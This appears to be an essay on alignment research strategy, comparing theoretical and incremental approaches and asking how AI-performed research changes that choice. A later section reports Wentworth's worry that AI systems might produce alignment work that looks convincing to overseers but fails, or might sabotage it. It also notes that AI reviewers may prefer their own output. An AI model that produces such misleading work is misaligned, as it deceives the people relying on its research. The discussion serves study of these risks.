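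His alternative is to study intelligence itself. He thinks Christiano was wrong to treat this as a rival to working with AI as companies actually build it. Even if engineers built a neural network without understanding intelligence, researchers could still use an understanding of intelligence to align the network.

Critics raised several objections:

- Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, pointed out that MIRI had for years planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, so the theorists' strategic judgement was no better. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan could fail harmlessly, since it began with the theory.
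- Advancing capabilities may simply have been easier than advancing alignment. If so, the outcome does not show that anyone made a mistake, and AI might have advanced almost as fast without these researchers.
- An early contributor to MIRI's kind of mathematics saw little connection between it and the AI systems people are now developing.
- Another reader thought intelligence too complicated for a theory as simple as those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said this about motion before Newton.

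The reply about Newton is weak evidence because it relies on a field that turned out to have a simple theory. Ngo accepts that some fields don't, and that he still has to explain why a better understanding of intelligence would help alignment more than it would help capabilities.

His history does show that an approach can do harm by bringing the deadline closer. If incremental work shortened the available time by a fifth in the worked example, the best possible chance of success would fall from 78 to 73 percent. That is a real loss, but accepting it would still be far better than abandoning incremental science. The history provides little evidence about whether more theory would have succeeded.

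### When AI does the research

These calculations treat the number of researchers as fixed, but AI is changing that. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of their October research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

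Suppose AI makes each incremental researcher as productive as five but doesn't speed up the direct attack on the barrier. The best share of researchers to put on the direct attack then rises from 26% to 51%, because fewer people are needed to do nearly all the useful incremental work. So if AI is better at routine research than at finding new concepts, more people should work on the barrier directly.

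AI may not stay better at routine research, however. Mathematics provides a comparison between a long human climb and an AI system that solved a harder problem directly. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length one pointing in every possible direction. In a plane, such a set can have zero area, and the Kakeya conjecture is that it must nevertheless have the full dimension of the space around it. Mathematicians approached the conjecture in stages:

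1. Roy Davies proved it for the plane in 1971.
2. In 1995 Thomas Wolff showed that a Kakeya set in three dimensions must have dimension at least 2.5.
3. In 2000 Nets Katz, Izabella Łaba and Terence Tao improved one version of this bound very slightly, and worked out what structure a counterexample would need.
4. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl ruled out one especially important kind of counterexample in 2022, and settled the three-dimensional case in 2025.

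The Kakeya conjecture is also the weakest of several related conjectures. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. It implies both the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem in analysis. The Kakeya conjecture was therefore the natural one to try first, since anyone who couldn't prove the weaker statement seemed to have little hope of proving the stronger one. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of local smoothing, which settled the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. By the next day, the proof was also in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

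The result exposes an ambiguity in bottleneck claims. Local smoothing could not be proved if the Kakeya conjecture were false, so it logically depended on the conjecture. But nobody had to prove the conjecture in all dimensions first. The fact that a goal requires X does not imply that researchers should work on X before the goal.

OpenAI's models learned from a literature that contains decades of techniques people developed for these problems, so the result doesn't show that the human steps were unnecessary. OpenAI's AI had also failed on more than 90 percent of the larger set of open problems that the company reported on earlier that month. Trying the hardest version first makes sense when attempts take little effort and a computer can reject the wrong ones.

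### Progress and plausible text

Alignment researchers usually have no equivalent of Lean to check their work. In January 2025 Wentworth argued that this is the main danger in handing alignment research to AI systems, more than deliberate sabotage. The systems would produce work that looks good to the people in charge but doesn't solve the problems of aligning much stronger AI, and those people would then build the stronger AI. Kitcher's model excludes this possibility because it assumes that anyone can recognise a correct answer.

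A small calculation shows why checking matters so much. Suppose AI proposes 1,000 solutions to a problem, 10 of them are right, and reviewers accept 9 of those 10.

| Share of wrong proposals that reviewers accept | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Accepted proposals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 1% | 9 | about 10 | 48% |
| None, as with a formal proof | 9 | 0 | 100% |

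If AI generates ten times as many proposals of the same quality, these percentages stay the same and the reviewers have ten times as much to read. If the reviewers instead accept a tenth as many mistaken proposals, the share of accepted proposals that are right rises from 8 to 48 percent.

AI can also help with the reviewing. It's often easier to find a flaw in an argument than to produce a sound one, and debate is an attempt to use this. Research on debate might therefore improve the step Wentworth worries about, which is one reason to doubt his dismissal of Bob. But AI reviewers can share the mistakes of AI researchers, and Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Before relying on such reviewers, people could hide known errors in alignment arguments and count how many the AI finds. This test is ordinary incremental science, and it would also help with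 a direct attack.
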